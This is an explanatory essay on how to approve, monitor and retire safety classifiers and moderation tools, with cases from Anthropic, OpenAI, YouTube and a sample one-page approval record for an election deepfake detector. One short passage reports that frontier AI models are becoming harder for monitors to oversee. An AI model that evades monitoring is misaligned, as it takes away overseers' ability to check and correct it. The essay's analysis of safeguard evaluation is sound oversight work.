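Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that, by September 2025, the classifiers produced half as many false positives as at the launch of Opus 4 and a tenth as many as when Anthropic first described them. These ratios don't show how many harmless requests the classifiers still blocked. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warned that material with little connection to weapons could trigger the classifiers, including encoded text, long instructions and git commit hashes (codes that identify versions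 of a program). Users could continue a blocked conversation with an older model.

The improvement ended in June 2026, when Fable 5 launched with a much broader biology block. Anthropic narrowed the block that August. A falling false-positive rate for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next model's rate, because a company may widen its safety margin again.

### Safety cases

In its 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to start by stating what the safeguards must achieve. Developers then describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan how to reassess them after launch, and explain why the evidence and the plan are good enough. Stating the requirement first makes it harder to choose a standard to fit the results. Developers also have to plan their monitoring before launch, when the plan can still affect whether they go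 ahead.

This kind of reasoning can form part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades. For a classifier that guards a hazardous model, the argument might be that experts need 40 hours to get past it, that few criminals would persist that long, and that the company can find and fix a successful attack within a week.

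*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and colleagues, estimates the risk from real attackers by measuring how much effort red-teamers need to defeat the safeguards, and updates the estimate after launch. The main practical benefit is that the company knows what would undermine its approval. If it approved the safeguards on the assumption that defeating them takes an expert 40 hours, and someone posts a method that takes ten minutes, it should reconsider immediately instead of waiting for the next review.

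A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI team with a launch date faces a similar temptation to start from the conclusion it needs. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should look for the weakest step in the safety case's argument.

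### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

Companies' safety policies are provisional too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examined 12 of them and found that all 12 allowed for updates to the policy and nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

Some policies let a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor does. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*,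 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have indicated that they, too, consider risk relative to competitors' models.

These clauses apply the idea of marginal risk, but some criminals won't switch to a less protected model. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and 80 would move to a rival's unprotected one. If the company's filter stops 90% of the remaining 20, removing it could let 18 more people succeed. The company saves money by assuming that everyone would switch, so it should have to provide evidence that they would.

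The rival may also improve its safeguards a month later. OpenAI's statement covers relaxing its requirements but not restoring them. Any relaxation could expire after 30 days unless the company can show that the rival's model is still available and poorly protected.

Uuk reports that in July 2026 the EU AI Office told signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose AI that they could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. This position is reasonable, but much depends on what the office accepts as exceptional.

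In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training more advanced models if their abilities outpaced its safety controls, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. But it also committed to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. A fixed minimum like this prevents companies from using one another's decisions to justify lowering their standards further.

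### OpenAI withdraws a detector

On January 31, 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier that estimated whether AI had written a text. In the company's own tests, the classifier labelled 26% of AI-written texts as likely AI-written and wrongly gave 9% of human-written texts the same label. OpenAI published both figures, warned people not to base decisions mainly on the result, and asked for feedback on whether such an imperfect tool was useful. On July 20 it withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy.

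Suppose a teacher had used the classifier on 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. It would have correctly flagged 52 and wrongly flagged 72. Accusing every flagged student would have meant about 1.4 false accusations for each cheat caught, which few teachers would accept. The launch figures were therefore enough to rule out the most obvious use, accusing students of cheating. OpenAI didn't need another six months to learn that the accuracy was low, but it could still learn whether people had a less harmful use for the classifier.

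OpenAI handled its classifier better than many organizations would have, since it admitted the errors at launch and later withdrew the tool. But it had not published an accuracy level below which it would do so. It announced the withdrawal in a note on the original web page, where a teacher who had used the classifier in March might never see it. When a company withdraws a tool that people have used to judge others, it should contact those users if it can and tell them to reconsider decisions they made using the tool.

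### YouTube relies on automated moderation

In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers out of their offices, the company let software remove more videos without human review. It expected more wrongful removals but preferred them to leaving harmful videos up, particularly those involving violent extremism or danger to children. To limit the harm to creators, it generally did not issue strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that only software had reviewed.

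YouTube's transparency figures show what happened.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

In September, YouTube said it was returning more of the work to human reviewers. Removals fell to about 7.9 million in the July to September quarter. The company had a reasonable case for its emergency policy, because the likely alternative was slower removal of some very harmful videos. It also had a fallback in mind from the start, because the reviewers would eventually return.

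#### Why appeals miss most mistakes

The 160,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals from April to June. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, so the other 98.6% weren't necessarily correct. If the software had been wrong as often about the rest as it was about the appealed ones, it would have wrongly removed about 5.6 million videos.

The true number was probably between 160,000 and 5.6 million. Many creators don't appeal because they know they broke the rules. Others no longer use the account, don't expect a fair hearing, or posted about an event that would be over before anyone replied. A rising success rate for appeals is still a useful warning, and the increase from 25% to 49% was a strong sign that removals had become less accurate.

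A company can properly measure the share of removals that are wrongful by drawing 1,000 removals at random and having people judge them without seeing the software's score. The result is accurate to within about three percentage points. At five minutes a video, the review takes about 83 hours, which is very little for a company that removes millions of videos.

#### Looking for misses

Appeals don't reveal false negatives, because someone whose harmful video stays up has no reason to complain. To find them, the company has to examine what the tool let through. YouTube does this by having people review a sample of the videos users watch. It estimated that in the last three months of 2020, 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules.

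Random sampling works poorly for rare harms. Suppose a tool passes a million items, of which 200 are harmful. A random sample of 2,000 would probably contain none of them. But if 150 of the 200 are among the 20,000 items that scored just below the threshold, a random sample of 2,000 from that group would contain about 15.

This method finds near misses but misses the 50 harmful items that the tool scored as clearly safe, which are more likely to be new kinds of attack. The company therefore also needs user reports and regular tests with new harmful items from people who didn't build the tool.

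### When a tool that passed gets worse

A tool's error rates can change even if nobody changes the tool. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fake videos, but then a new generator appears and the detector catches only 20% of its fakes. Once half of all fakes come from the new generator, the catch rate falls to 50%. The detector also raises fewer flags, so a manager who watches only the number of flags might conclude that there are fewer fakes.

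Monitors of AI models have a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

An approval should name the versions of the model and the tool that the team tested, and require a new test when either changes substantially. The FDA similarly requires developers to ask permission before they modify a test that has an emergency use authorization. Retesting everything after each small update would be impractical, but a script can run a few hundred standard items every night and alert someone if the results change.

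### Temporary measures that become permanent

Someone who switches off a safeguard may take the blame for the next harm, while leaving it on makes many people each lose a little. This makes it easy to keep renewing a temporary measure, as France did with its video trial. Britain reintroduced income tax in 1842 for three years. The tax is still legally temporary and expires every April unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament always does because the government depends on the money.

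An expiry date can work if renewal is a real decision. Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, which gave investigators broad access to business records, was originally due to expire on December 31, 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly but failed to agree on another extension in March 2020. It lapsed more than 14 years late, but without an expiry date, opponents would have had to pass a new law to end it.

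Provisional approval of an AI safeguard should expire by default. Anyone who wants to renew it should have to present new results to a reviewer outside the team that runs the safeguard. After one renewal, the reviewer should either approve the safeguard fully or withdraw it. A provisional safeguard can rightly become permanent. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, for example, began as a precaution, but keeping them is right if later models can help people make weapons.

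Automatic expiry is dangerous if a hazardous product is allowed on the market only because of the safeguard. If a classifier's approval lapses because somebody missed a meeting, the model should not start running without the classifier. The product's approval should lapse too, or the company should switch to a stricter safeguard that it has already tested.

### A one-page approval record

The conditions for a provisional approval can fit on one page. The example is for a hypothetical tool that a video platform wants to use before an election on May 16, 2027. The tool looks for AI-generated clips of candidates, and people decide whether to label them.

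| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help reviewers find AI-generated clips that could mislead voters about what a candidate said or did |
| Permitted actions | The software may send a clip to reviewers and stop recommending it for up to two hours. Two reviewers who agree may add the label "AI-generated". |
| Forbidden actions | The software may not label or remove a clip, or penalise an account |
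| Versions tested | Detector 1.3, on clips from six video generators |
| Measured errors | Flagged 30 of 600 real political clips (5%). Caught 140 of 200 fakes (70%). |
| Expected workload | 2,000 clips a day, of which about 20 are fake: 14 correct flags and 99 false ones |
| Owner | Ana Reyes, head of election operations, with a deputy on call at night |
| Appeal route | Anyone who posted or appears in a labelled clip can appeal from the label. A new reviewer answers within four hours, or one hour in the last two days. |
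| Monitoring | An outside fact-checker rechecks every label within a day. Each week, people outside the team test the tool on 100 new fakes. |
| Lower the threshold | If it catches fewer than 60 of the 100 fakes and reviewers have time for more flags |
| Raise the threshold | If it flags more than 8% of real clips on two days in a row, or more than 10% of flags wait over two hours |
| Withdraw | If it catches fewer than 40 of the 100 fakes, if three labels in seven days prove wrong, or if appeals stop working for 12 hours |
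| After withdrawal | Reviewers work from user reports and the most-watched clips. The platform corrects wrong labels and notifies everyone who shared the clips. |
| Review and end dates | Review every Monday, and daily from May 10. Approval ends on May 23 unless someone outside the election team renews it after seeing new results. |

Only about 12% of the tool's flags are correct, which would be unacceptable if it labelled clips by itself. In this deployment, a real clip that is wrongly flagged loses at most two hours of recommendations. At ten minutes per flag, review takes about 19 hours of work a day, so the platform needs at least three reviewers each day, and more for quick decisions at night.

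The second reviewer is worth the extra cost. Over four weeks, reviewers will look at about 2,800 real clips that the software has wrongly flagged. If one reviewer mistakes 1% of these for fakes, the platform will falsely label 28 real recordings of candidates. If a second reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, only about three will remain over the four weeks. At that rate, three wrong labels in a single week would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so they would probably mean something has changed.

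The thresholds for action must also allow for chance in the weekly tests. A detector that still catches 70% of fakes will score below 60 out of 100 only about once in 80 weeks. If it scores below 60 while reviewers already have too many flags, changing its flagging threshold can't solve both problems. Reyes then has to find more reviewers, get the detector repaired or withdraw it.

Reyes's deputy should be able to withdraw the tool at any hour without anyone else's approval, because a mistaken withdrawal does limited harm as long as reviewers can still search for fakes themselves. Turning it back on should require fresh test results and the agreement of someone outside the team. There may be no time for either in the last two days before the vote, so the reviewers should practise working without the tool before then.
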